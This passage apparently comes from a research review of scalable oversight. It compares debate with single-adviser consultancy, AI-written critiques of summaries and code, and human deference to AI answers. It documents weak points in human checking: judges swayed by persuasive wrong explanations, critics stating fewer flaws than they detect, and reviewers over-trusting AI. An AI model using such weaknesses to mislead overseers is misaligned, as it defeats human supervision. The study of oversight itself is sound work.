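| | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate group | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Everyone who read a debate and answered the question it was about | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
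| Consultancy group | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who started with a wrong belief. The single adviser in consultancy corrected slightly more of them, but the difference is well within chance. However, judges who started out right were about four times as likely to end up wrong after consultancy as after debate. This is the experiment's strongest statistical evidence of a difference between the two methods (p ≈ 0.001), although nobody planned the comparison in advance.

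This makes sense because judges in a debate always hear a case for keeping their initial answer, whether it is right or wrong. A single adviser may give them only the case against it. Debate therefore makes it harder to talk judges out of a right answer, but also harder to correct a wrong one.

The single adviser was very persuasive. Of the 41 people who started with the right answer, 18 switched. If half the advisers were wrong, about 20 of the 41 had an adviser who argued against them, so nearly all of those 20 switched, unless some people switched even though their adviser agreed with them. On COVID-19, only half of the people with a wrong adviser switched. People probably give up a guess about mirror molecules more easily than an opinion about vaccines, but Claude Opus 4.5 may also argue better than GPT-4o.

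In open consultancy, an adviser that is usually correct would correct many mistaken people and mislead few. Debate could then do worse than consultancy, because it gives every wrong answer a capable defender. Neither experiment tested this.

In a study by Carro and colleagues, people with a false general belief were not noticeably harder to correct through debate than people with a true one, though the groups were small. Among those who began with the wrong specific answer, 13 of 36 people with the false belief switched to the right one, as did 6 of 18 with the true belief, which is about one in three in both cases. The paper reports that debate helps people with the false belief more. Their accuracy in the debate group rose by 24 points, compared with 9 for people with the true belief, because more people with the false belief began with the wrong answer.

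Even after the gain, people with the false general belief were right only 44% of the time. Their accuracy after debate or discussion was at most 48% in every version of the experiment.

### Strong opinions and weak ones

Both experiments compare debate with consultancy, but they differ in nearly every other respect. The COVID-19 judges had opinions on a publicly contested subject, and they talked with the advisers in both formats. The technology judges started with an average confidence of about 58 out of 100, and they could question the single adviser but only read the debate. Part of the difference between debate and consultancy in that experiment may therefore come from the conversation, which perhaps made the adviser more persuasive.

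Both teams nevertheless found that consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned side, did not improve accuracy, and that debate was better at preserving correct answers. This result is fairly dependable because the two studies had such different designs. There is good evidence that debate corrects weakly held mistaken beliefs, but poor evidence that it corrects strongly held ones. The COVID-19 sceptics most resemble committed believers in something false, but the 4.7-point result for them is statistically weak and only compares debate with consultancy.

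Sceptics were also sometimes right about the particular claims. To test whether debate can correct a strong false belief, an experimenter would need to count only sessions in which a confident judge began with the wrong answer, and would need enough of them to compare debate with consultancy.

Both teams also tried language models as judges. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates when told to judge as a particular kind of person, and after 69.8% without such instructions. When Carro and colleagues assigned no beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 from 72% to 48%, and made no reliable difference to the other models' accuracy.

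### Does a correction carry over to related questions?

A person who learns that Concorde carried passengers should also do better on other questions about supersonic flight. Carro and colleagues tested this by having 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for instance, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

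These judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second question, after it. Judges who answered the question that was debated did almost the same, at 57.6%, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The numbers are too imprecise to support that, because the true difference between the two groups could be more than ten points in either direction, and 58.4% is not reliably better than chance. The second question may also have been easier for some people.

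Even a clear success would have shown only that a debate on one question can help people answer a closely related one. The debaters had to argue for the general statement as well as the narrow one, so the debate on the 1970s ban already covered whether supersonic passenger flights existed. Anyone who believes they existed can infer the likely answer about the accident.

### Accepting only confident verdicts

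A supervisor who can't trust every verdict could act only on the confident ones and send the rest elsewhere. Carro and colleagues tried this on judges who had read debates. With no filter, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. This rose to 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to only 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts.

A judge's confidence is therefore some evidence that the verdict is right, but a quarter of the most confident verdicts were still wrong. Khan and colleagues' judges, who could rely on verified quotations from a story, were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. A decisive quotation is a good reason to be sure, but someone who has read 600 words about exascale computing may be sure because the argument sounded competent or agreed with what they already thought.

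How well this filter works also depends on how the judge became confident. After consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. In the debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy also rose. The scale runs from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so 73 doesn't mean a 73% chance of being right. Still, a supervisor who accepted only confident verdicts from the consultancy group would have had little protection against wrong ones.

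People who were less confident before the debate seemed to gain about four points more from it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Voting and discussion

Several judges may do better than one, and simulated voting produced the largest gains in the experiment. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and counted each group's majority as its answer. The majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

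Some of this gain comes from the arithmetic of voting. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters when each is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time. The 324 judges who read debates were right 48.5% of the time before and 58.6% after. From those numbers, the formula for majority votes predicts that groups would be right 47.8% of the time before and 62.8% after. The ten-point gain for individuals becomes a fifteen-point gain for groups, partly because voting lowers the starting accuracy. The groups' actual final accuracy was 62.5%, almost exactly as predicted and only about four points better than one person deciding alone. Weighting votes by confidence produced two more correct groups out of 72.

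The formula also assumes that judges make mistakes independently. When most of a group held the false general belief, the majority was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and 41.7% after it. Adding judges with the same mistaken belief would probably make such a group's verdict worse, since each is more likely to be wrong than right. A supervisor would need to find judges who disagree about the subject before the debate, which requires knowing which beliefs matter.

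In a separate part of the experiment, people read a debate, answered alone, and then joined a text chat with one to three other judges and a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it. Of 127 people, 6 switched from a wrong answer to the right one during the chat and 7 switched from right to wrong. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Other participants chatted with two language models, each arguing for one of the answers, without being told what they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, or three more correct people out of 105, and their confidence rose by five points. If several people are available to judge a debate, these results favor collecting their answers separately and counting them before any discussion.

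## Do AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code?

People who read AI-written critiques find more flaws in summaries and code than people without them. There is much less evidence that they judge the whole piece of work more accurately. In the most direct tests, the gains in accuracy from AI-written critiques were too small to distinguish from chance.

A debate ends with a choice between two answers, so an experimenter can count the correct choices. Critiques are harder to score because a critique can help a person find a flaw, be preferred to a rival critique, or lead the person to a correct verdict, and it can do one of these without the others. Suppose a program has a serious bug on line 12. A critique may lead a person to the bug, but the person may think it harmless and wrongly approve the program. People may prefer a critique only because it is clearer. A critique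 that describes a nonexistent bug may also lead a person to reject a good program.

### Flaws in summaries

The first large experiment, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), measured how many flaws people found in summaries. The researchers trained language models at OpenAI to criticize summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting or a city's measures against the coronavirus. Paid contractors then wrote as many different critiques of a summary as they could. Half worked alone, and the other half also saw up to eight critiques from the model. The second group could copy any of these with a click and edit it, but they edited only 15% of the ones they copied.

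The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others as well as they could. The same people also wrote misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that a reader would take a long time to notice. They recorded the critique that would expose each flaw, so the researchers had known flaws to count.

Contractors with AI help wrote about 50% more critiques than those without it. They spent little extra time, and any difference in time disappeared after adjusting for the number of critiques they wrote. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor flaws, usually something the summary had left out, but contractors with help also reported a larger number of major and critical flaws.

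A higher count could mean that people copied bad critiques, so the planted flaws are better evidence. Contractors found them 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The paper describes this as 50% more often, but the percentages imply about two-thirds more. Each percentage has a standard error of five points, so a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Even with eight critiques to read, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

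The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 73% of the critiques that contractors wrote alone and 71% of those written with AI help. The help raised the number of valid critiques per summary from 0.62 to 0.96, but these figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

It's harder to say whether help made the contractors' overall ratings more accurate. For summaries written by the model, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when contractors had help, and the share in which they found any fault rose from 54% to 78%. The lower ratings are more accurate only if the ratings given without help were too generous. Contractors may have noticed real omissions, but a list of small complaints can also make a good summary look bad, and the averages don't show whether ratings fell only for bad summaries.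 Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one.

People aren't very consistent judges of critiques either. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, the summary says only that a story is about a world with an eighth day. The model wrote several critiques saying the summary should mention a group called the Transitioners. The contractor marked one as helpful and two almost identically worded ones as unhelpful, though perhaps only because they were repeats.

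### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critique can only help if the model puts the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues worried that a model might be able to tell that a summary was bad without being able to tell a person why. They trained the same model to do two tasks: estimate the probability that a summary has a flaw, which they call discrimination, and write a critique. They then compared the two abilities:

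1. The model writes two summaries of the same part of a text.
2. To test discrimination, the researchers keep the summary to which the model gives the lower probability of having a flaw.
3. To test critique, the model writes one critique of each summary. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the summary with the less severe flaw.
4. People rate the summaries that each method kept.

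If discrimination selects better summaries than critique does, the model's probabilities contain information that its critiques leave out. This difference is called the discriminator-critique gap. The researchers found a gap for summaries, which was about the same size in large and small models, and another for logic puzzles. Critique did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The comparison favors critique because someone checks each critique, so a model can guess at a flaw and get credit if the guess is right.

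Because of gaps like this, it is risky to treat a short or trivial critique as reassurance. In another of the paper's examples, the model summarized an article about Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, who wanted a narrower view of human rights. The model estimated a 51% chance that its summary had a flaw, but all five of its critiques were about the spelling of "principals", which should have been "principles". None addressed whether the summary described Pompeo's argument correctly.

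However, the gap may not measure hidden knowledge well. A model might recognize a careless contractor's writing style and guess that the summary is bad without having noticed any particular flaw. In later work on code, OpenAI researchers looked at the 10% of cases in which their best discriminator was most confidently wrong, and critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The discriminator's verdict is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what a critic can point out.

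### Bugs in code

That later work is by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They built CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors created most of the training material by putting bugs into the code:

1. A contractor edits a piece of ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
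2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The contractor compares three critiques by models with one based on the contractor's own description. Each gets scores from 1 to 7 for catching the bug, missing other serious problems, inventing problems, nitpicking and overall quality.
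4. The researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the overall rankings. They then use reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Adding bugs helps because the contractor then knows at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained without the altered code did much worse. But the contractor can't check the critique's other claims against a known bug, so training could still reward a false claim that sounds right.

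The human reviewers were contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about fifty minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with some of the libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

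On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred critiques written by models to those written by people more than 80% of the time, without knowing who had written each one. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time. The first test favored CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on inserted bugs, while the second favored people because it included only mistakes that a person had already noticed.

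To test people and the critic together, the researchers gave contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. The contractors could keep, edit or delete these comments, or add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The results below are for ChatGPT's own mistakes.

| Who wrote the critique | How fully it covered the serious problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks | Preferred to a critique by a person alone |
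|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | Least fully | Fewest | |
| CriticGPT alone | More fully than a person | Most | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT | About as fully as CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% |

CriticGPT made people's reviews more complete, and people removed some of its false claims. But contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments still submitted more invented bugs and nitpicks than those who started with a blank form.

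OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced these results, says that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This matches the 60.4% in the table, which is how often contractors preferred the critiques written with help, not how often the people who wrote them were right about the code.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had called flawless. Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer checked the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate group of "flawless" answers, reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

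The comparison suggests critics can find errors that people overlook, but it probably exaggerates how much they change people's minds. The 24% comes only from answers CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse on average. It also counts every lowered rating as a success, including any where the critique misled the reviewer. In the other 76%, the reviewer did not think the critique had found anything so serious.

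### More real flaws and more false ones

A critic that makes more comments will usually catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms, so people reading its review have to work out which comments matter. In one of the paper's examples, a Python function should open a file only if it is in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks only whether the file's location begins with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT pointed out this security flaw. It also objected that the code opens files only for reading and that an error message might reveal internal details, but McAleese and colleagues say it overstated how serious these other issues were.

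The researchers could adjust how much CriticGPT wrote. For each piece of code, they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which cover more of the serious problems but contain more invented ones. *Recall* is the share of real flaws that a critic raises, and *precision* is the share of its comments that describe real flaws. McAleese and colleagues could improve one at the expense of the other, but they didn't know which balance would produce the most accurate human ratings.

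Whether AI-written critiques help depends on the judge, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a judge has to approve or reject 100 short programs, of which 20 have one flaw each and 80 are sound. A cautious critic makes 10 comments, 8 of them correct. A prolific critic makes 48 comments, 16 of them correct. Each false comment concerns a different sound program. The judge always recognizes a real flaw when a critic describes it, but sometimes believes a false comment too. The judge rejects any program with a comment they believe.

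| | Cautious critic | Prolific critic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments to check | 10 | 48 |
| Real flaws raised, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| False comments | 2 | 32 |
| Precision | 80% | 33% |
| Recall | 40% | 80% |
| Correct verdicts if the judge believes no false comments | 88 | 96 |
| Correct verdicts if the judge believes a quarter of them | 87.5 | 88 |
| Correct verdicts if the judge believes half of them | 87 | 80 |

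The prolific critic finds twice as many real flaws (8 more), but it also reports 30 more false ones. It therefore leads to better verdicts only if the judge believes fewer than 8 in 30 of the false ones, or about 27%. A judge who believes half of them gets 80 verdicts right, which is no better than approving every program without reading it.

The prolific critic's comments also take longer to check. If each comment takes five minutes, the judge needs four hours for the prolific critic's comments and 50 minutes for the cautious critic's. A tired judge may start believing or dismissing comments without checking them, and people sometimes accept wrong explanations even when they aren't tired.

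Counting correct verdicts gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake. If approving a flawed program could crash a hospital's computers, while rejecting a sound one adds an hour of testing, the prolific critic may be the better choice even for a gullible judge. The cautious critic is better if false alarms waste a lot of time or money, or if frequent false alarms would lead people to ignore the critic.

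### Do people reach better verdicts?

McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people tell correct code from incorrect code, using difficult programming-competition problems. They had ChatGPT write many solutions and used automatic tests to find pairs in which one solution was right and the other wrong. Contractors were given a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy.

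The researchers suspect that the critics were too weak. They needed many attempts by ChatGPT to produce pairs that were hard for people to judge, but they used only one critique of each solution. The critic was also an early version without the 28-candidate search. A much stronger critic might therefore help, and the experiment would be easy to repeat with current models because the tests provide a correct answer.

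Saunders and colleagues had similar trouble two years earlier. They asked people to choose the better of two answers, and treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as correct. Human-written critiques improved accuracy significantly, but the improvement from model-written critiques was within the noise. This standard could also hide a real benefit, because if all five people missed a flaw that a critique revealed to the person being tested, that person's better choice would count as a mistake.

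Critiques written by people had a more positive result, which suggests that the format isn't the problem. The contractors in 2022 rated the model's critiques as substantially less helpful than people's, but model-written critiques might help as much once they are equally good.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports some gains in accuracy when people checked an AI's critiques of exam answers rather than the answers themselves. The small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 46.1% of a set of questions from the mathematics section of China's college entrance exam. People who checked its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who checked its critiques were right 56.3% of the time.

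Those figures suggest that people can improve on an AI's answers even when the AI is better than they are at answering alone, and the paper reports this pattern across its tasks. But the critiques added only three points. The percentages are consistent with 128 judgments at each stage. If that is the number, three points is four more correct judgments, which could easily be luck. People also became more confident. With a larger Qwen model, their average confidence on the mathematics questions rose from 2.19 when answering the questions to 3.63 when checking critiques.

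Evidence that critiques help people find flaws has nevertheless shaped plans for supervising advanced AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites both OpenAI experiments to support showing critiques to the people who rate an AI's behavior. It adds that people may struggle to tell whether a critique is accurate, and proposes having another AI criticize the critique, which is a form of debate.

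### Code review and peer review

Studies of professional programmers are less encouraging than the results with contractors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with and without an AI-written review. The AI reviews changed which parts of the code developers paid attention to and helped them find more minor problems, but developers did not find additional serious ones, finish sooner or feel more confident. The extra critiques in the 2022 summary experiment were also mostly about minor flaws, but the contractors did find some additional serious ones.

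The change in attention may explain part of this. Someone reviewing code alone has to decide where to look, and may go straight to the riskiest part. A reviewer given a list of comments has those to check first. This helps if the list includes the serious bug. Otherwise, the reviewer may spend the time on small problems and never reach the bug.

The same paper cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but they complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and the average pull request took longer to close. Acting on a comment is some evidence that it was useful, but it doesn't show that the developers made better decisions about which changes to accept.

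*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One presented a complete AI review at the start, and the other answered developers' questions. Developers generally preferred to start with the AI's review, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Starting with the AI's review also gives the AI more influence over what developers look at, so the version they prefer may not lead to the best verdicts.

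There are larger surveys on scientific peer review. The organizers of AAAI-26, a major AI conference, added AI-written reviews to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyzes 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and committee members, who preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This is strong evidence of preference, but an author or reviewer may think a critique is accurate without checking it.

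For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined individual AI-written criticisms of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Several scientists noted that the AI had read the paper's computer code, which human reviewers rarely do, and one confirmed an error in how the paper's authors had separated their data. But another scientist thought a criticism seemed correct but admitted to not having read all the code, and one wrote, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code." Even expert ratings of AI critiques can therefore depend on partial checks or on another AI.

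Peer review also lacks ground truth for most of what matters. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) surveys reviewing criteria and concludes that only the completeness of a paper's reporting can be checked fairly reliably at the time of the decision. Technical errors may stay hidden until much later, and nobody can know in advance how important a paper will be. An experiment on peer review can therefore show that a critique changed a reviewer's score, but usually not that the new score is better.

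A critique could change scores through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears. Wang and colleagues warn that early judgments in peer review may anchor later ones. If every reviewer starts from the same AI critique, their scores may agree because of the critique rather than the paper, and asking several reviewers would add little. A supervisor could reduce this risk by having reviewers record their verdicts before they see the critique.

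A large experiment on anchoring is feasible. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) randomly assigned reviewers at ICML, another major AI conference, to a stricter policy on the use of language models (1,008 reviewers) or a more permissive one (912), and 940 papers had reviewers from both groups. A similar experiment could measure anchoring by giving some reviewers an AI critique before they form an opinion and others the same critique afterwards.

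*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) studied reviewers who received AI comments on reviews they had already written. The reviewers welcomed help with making their reviews clearer but resisted comments that challenged their assessment of the paper under review. They had already committed to an opinion, so people who see an AI's critique before forming one may resist it less.

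## When do people defer to the AI instead of checking it?

People often get an answer from an AI that is usually right, without a critique that might reveal errors, and have to decide whether to check it. They tend to defer when they can't answer the question themselves. In three experiments, people who tried to check were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result, but people could have achieved part of it without checking anything.

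### A chat assistant that often made mistakes

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question an unreliable chat assistant, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. One group answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Another group had five minutes to answer each QuALITY question, too little time to read the 5,000-word story it was about. Every question had four options.

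| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The model, using the best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

With the assistant, people were about ten points more accurate than the model at its best, and 18 to 28 points more accurate than they were alone. They found several ways to test the assistant. On MMLU, they asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or cleared the assistant's memory and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the story.

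The results come from only four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group, who had scored 84% or 89% alone, because someone who outperforms the model doesn't represent a supervisor who needs its help. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which wouldn't be possible for a supervisor with a real problem. This probably taught people little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points from the first half of the work to the second.

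People also became too confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% when they worked alone to 80% with the assistant, and that 80% was higher than their accuracy. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### Answering if you know and deferring if you don't

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the MMLU conversations. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the assistant were the main reason people succeeded, longer conversations should have gone with higher accuracy.

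The pattern fits a simpler rule, in which people give their own answer if they know it and otherwise accept the assistant's. But hard questions could also produce the pattern, because people ask more about questions that puzzle them and are more likely to get those questions wrong. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the rule probably contributed to the result.

People can score higher by answering the questions they know and copying the AI's answers to the rest. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, getting 15 right, for a score of 55%. An assistant is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the assistant's answers to the other 60, 36 of the copied answers are right, for a total score of 76%. This is higher than either would score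 alone, although the person hasn't noticed any of the 24 mistakes in the copied answers.

If k is the share of answers the person knows and m is the assistant's accuracy, then

accuracy with the rule = k + (1 − k) × m

gain over the assistant alone = k × (1 − m)

The second formula shows why the gain shrinks as the assistant improves. For a person who knows 40 of the 100 answers:

| Assistant's accuracy | Accuracy with the rule | Gain over the assistant | Mistakes the person copies |
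|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 16 points | 24 |
| 80% | 88% | 8 points | 12 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points | 3 |

The gain may disappear even sooner, because a better assistant will probably know most of what an ordinary person knows, so its remaining mistakes will be on questions the person can't answer. Suppose the 80% assistant is right on all 40 familiar questions and on 40 of the others. The rule then scores 80%, the same as the assistant, and the person copies all 20 of its mistakes.

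The formula comes close to the MMLU result. If people who score 57.2% alone on four-option questions know some answers and guess the rest, they must know about 43%. With a model that is also right 57.2% of the time, the formula gives 75.6%, and people actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since people can't always tell which answers they know, and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. Still, people could have reached this score without catching the model in a mistake.

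The QuALITY result is better evidence of checking. Conversation length was unrelated to accuracy, and Recchia and colleagues argue that the rule would have helped little because nobody had time to read the whole story. But people could search the story for a quotation or a distinctive word, so they could judge the assistant by more than its own claims.

### Questions that few people could answer

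Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the rule would not help much. They gave 192 people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered one question per subject with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, but could not search the web. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on three of each person's four. They told people that the model was usually right and taught them the questioning techniques from the 2022 experiment. Half the people also read the model's argument for each option before talking to it.

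| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| The model, asked directly | 75% |
| People with the model | 69% |
| People with the model and an argument for each answer | 73% |

People did reliably worse than the model without the arguments (p = 0.003) and about as well as the model with them, but the planned tests showed no reliable benefit from the arguments. Offering some people a bonus for good questioning made no difference.

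A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), helps explain the shortfall. Each person faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (38%) got it right, below the 50% expected from guessing. People's overall accuracy of 71% implies that they got about 100 of the other 576 questions wrong, even though the model's direct answer was right. Departing from the model's direct answers therefore lost them more correct answers than it gained, although the model sometimes changed its own answer during a conversation.

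In 20 of the 72 successes, the model argued for the right answer when the person talked to it, so there was no mistake left to catch. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

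The arguments for both answers helped people when the model's direct answer was wrong (p < 0.001), though this comparison wasn't planned in advance. But they also made people less confident in an assistant that was usually right, so people's Brier scores were slightly worse.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

The result might have been weak because participants were hurried and couldn't look anything up. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered the same kinds of subjects, with surgery as the medical one. People gave a probability for each option, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final verdict. They knew that GPT-4's answers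 were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

Half of the people also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one problem, people had to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about only being able to cry at a funeral. GPT-4 preferred the version with *klaku*, which it translated as "cry", to the one with *krixa*, which it translated as "scream". In its first two research questions, it suggested looking up the exact meanings of those words.

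This guidance gave no overall advantage. People with it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74% (p = 0.19). Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse, but the difference disappeared among the other 39, who were given revised instructions and $15 for every right answer. Experts who reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

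Both groups would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answers, scored 73%. The two best in this group scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer makes good researchers less accurate, but the possibility is worth testing properly.

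People's confidence in GPT-4's answers rose when they read the answers and rose again after they did research, even when the answers were wrong. The research still helped somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

People can reasonably become more confident in an answer when a search finds nothing wrong with it. Suppose an adviser is right on 75 of 100 questions, and a researcher's checks expose 10 of the 25 mistakes without ever casting doubt on a right answer. Of the 90 answers that survive, 75 are right, so the researcher's confidence in each of them, including the 15 wrong ones, should rise from 75% to 83%. But confidence in the 10 exposed mistakes should fall to zero, so average confidence in all 25 wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers went up, which suggests that people overlooked evidence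 against GPT-4 or became too confident when they found none.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe information that fits what one already thinks. The relevant beliefs here are about the AI, rather than about the disease as in the COVID-19 experiment. Participants' accounts support this explanation. Several had become more confident only because nothing they found contradicted GPT-4. One, after struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

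The paper also cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People working with AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but they did better than either alone when people were better at it. This may be because people need to know the subject to tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

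An AI's explanation could help a person notice a mistake, because it gives them reasoning to check. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* by asking 80 people to judge 20 factual claims each. Half the claims were true, and other people had written all of them to be hard to judge. One group of participants saw only the claim, and a second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A third group saw the claim with a short explanation by GPT-3.5, based on the same passages, of why it was true or false. A fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw two explanations, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false.

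| What people saw | All claims | When GPT-3.5's single explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | | 73% | 56% |

Averaged over all claims, reading one explanation helped people as much as reading the passages, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did much worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so there was little sign that they had become suspicious. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it.

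People who did reject a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 wrote that this was false, but then wrote that he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a New York cemetery. A reader could catch that mistake without knowing anything about Hughes.

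People who saw both the explanation and the passages did not reliably do better than people who saw only one of them. Most people who saw both said they relied on the passages, but when the explanation was wrong, they still did worse than people who saw only the passages.

When GPT-3.5 explained both sides of a claim instead of one, people's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. People could no longer copy one verdict, so they usually picked the side that seemed more convincing. This led to mistakes when GPT-3.5 invented facts for the wrong side. For example, one false claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The explanation against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but the explanation for it repeated that he was third, and some people believed it.

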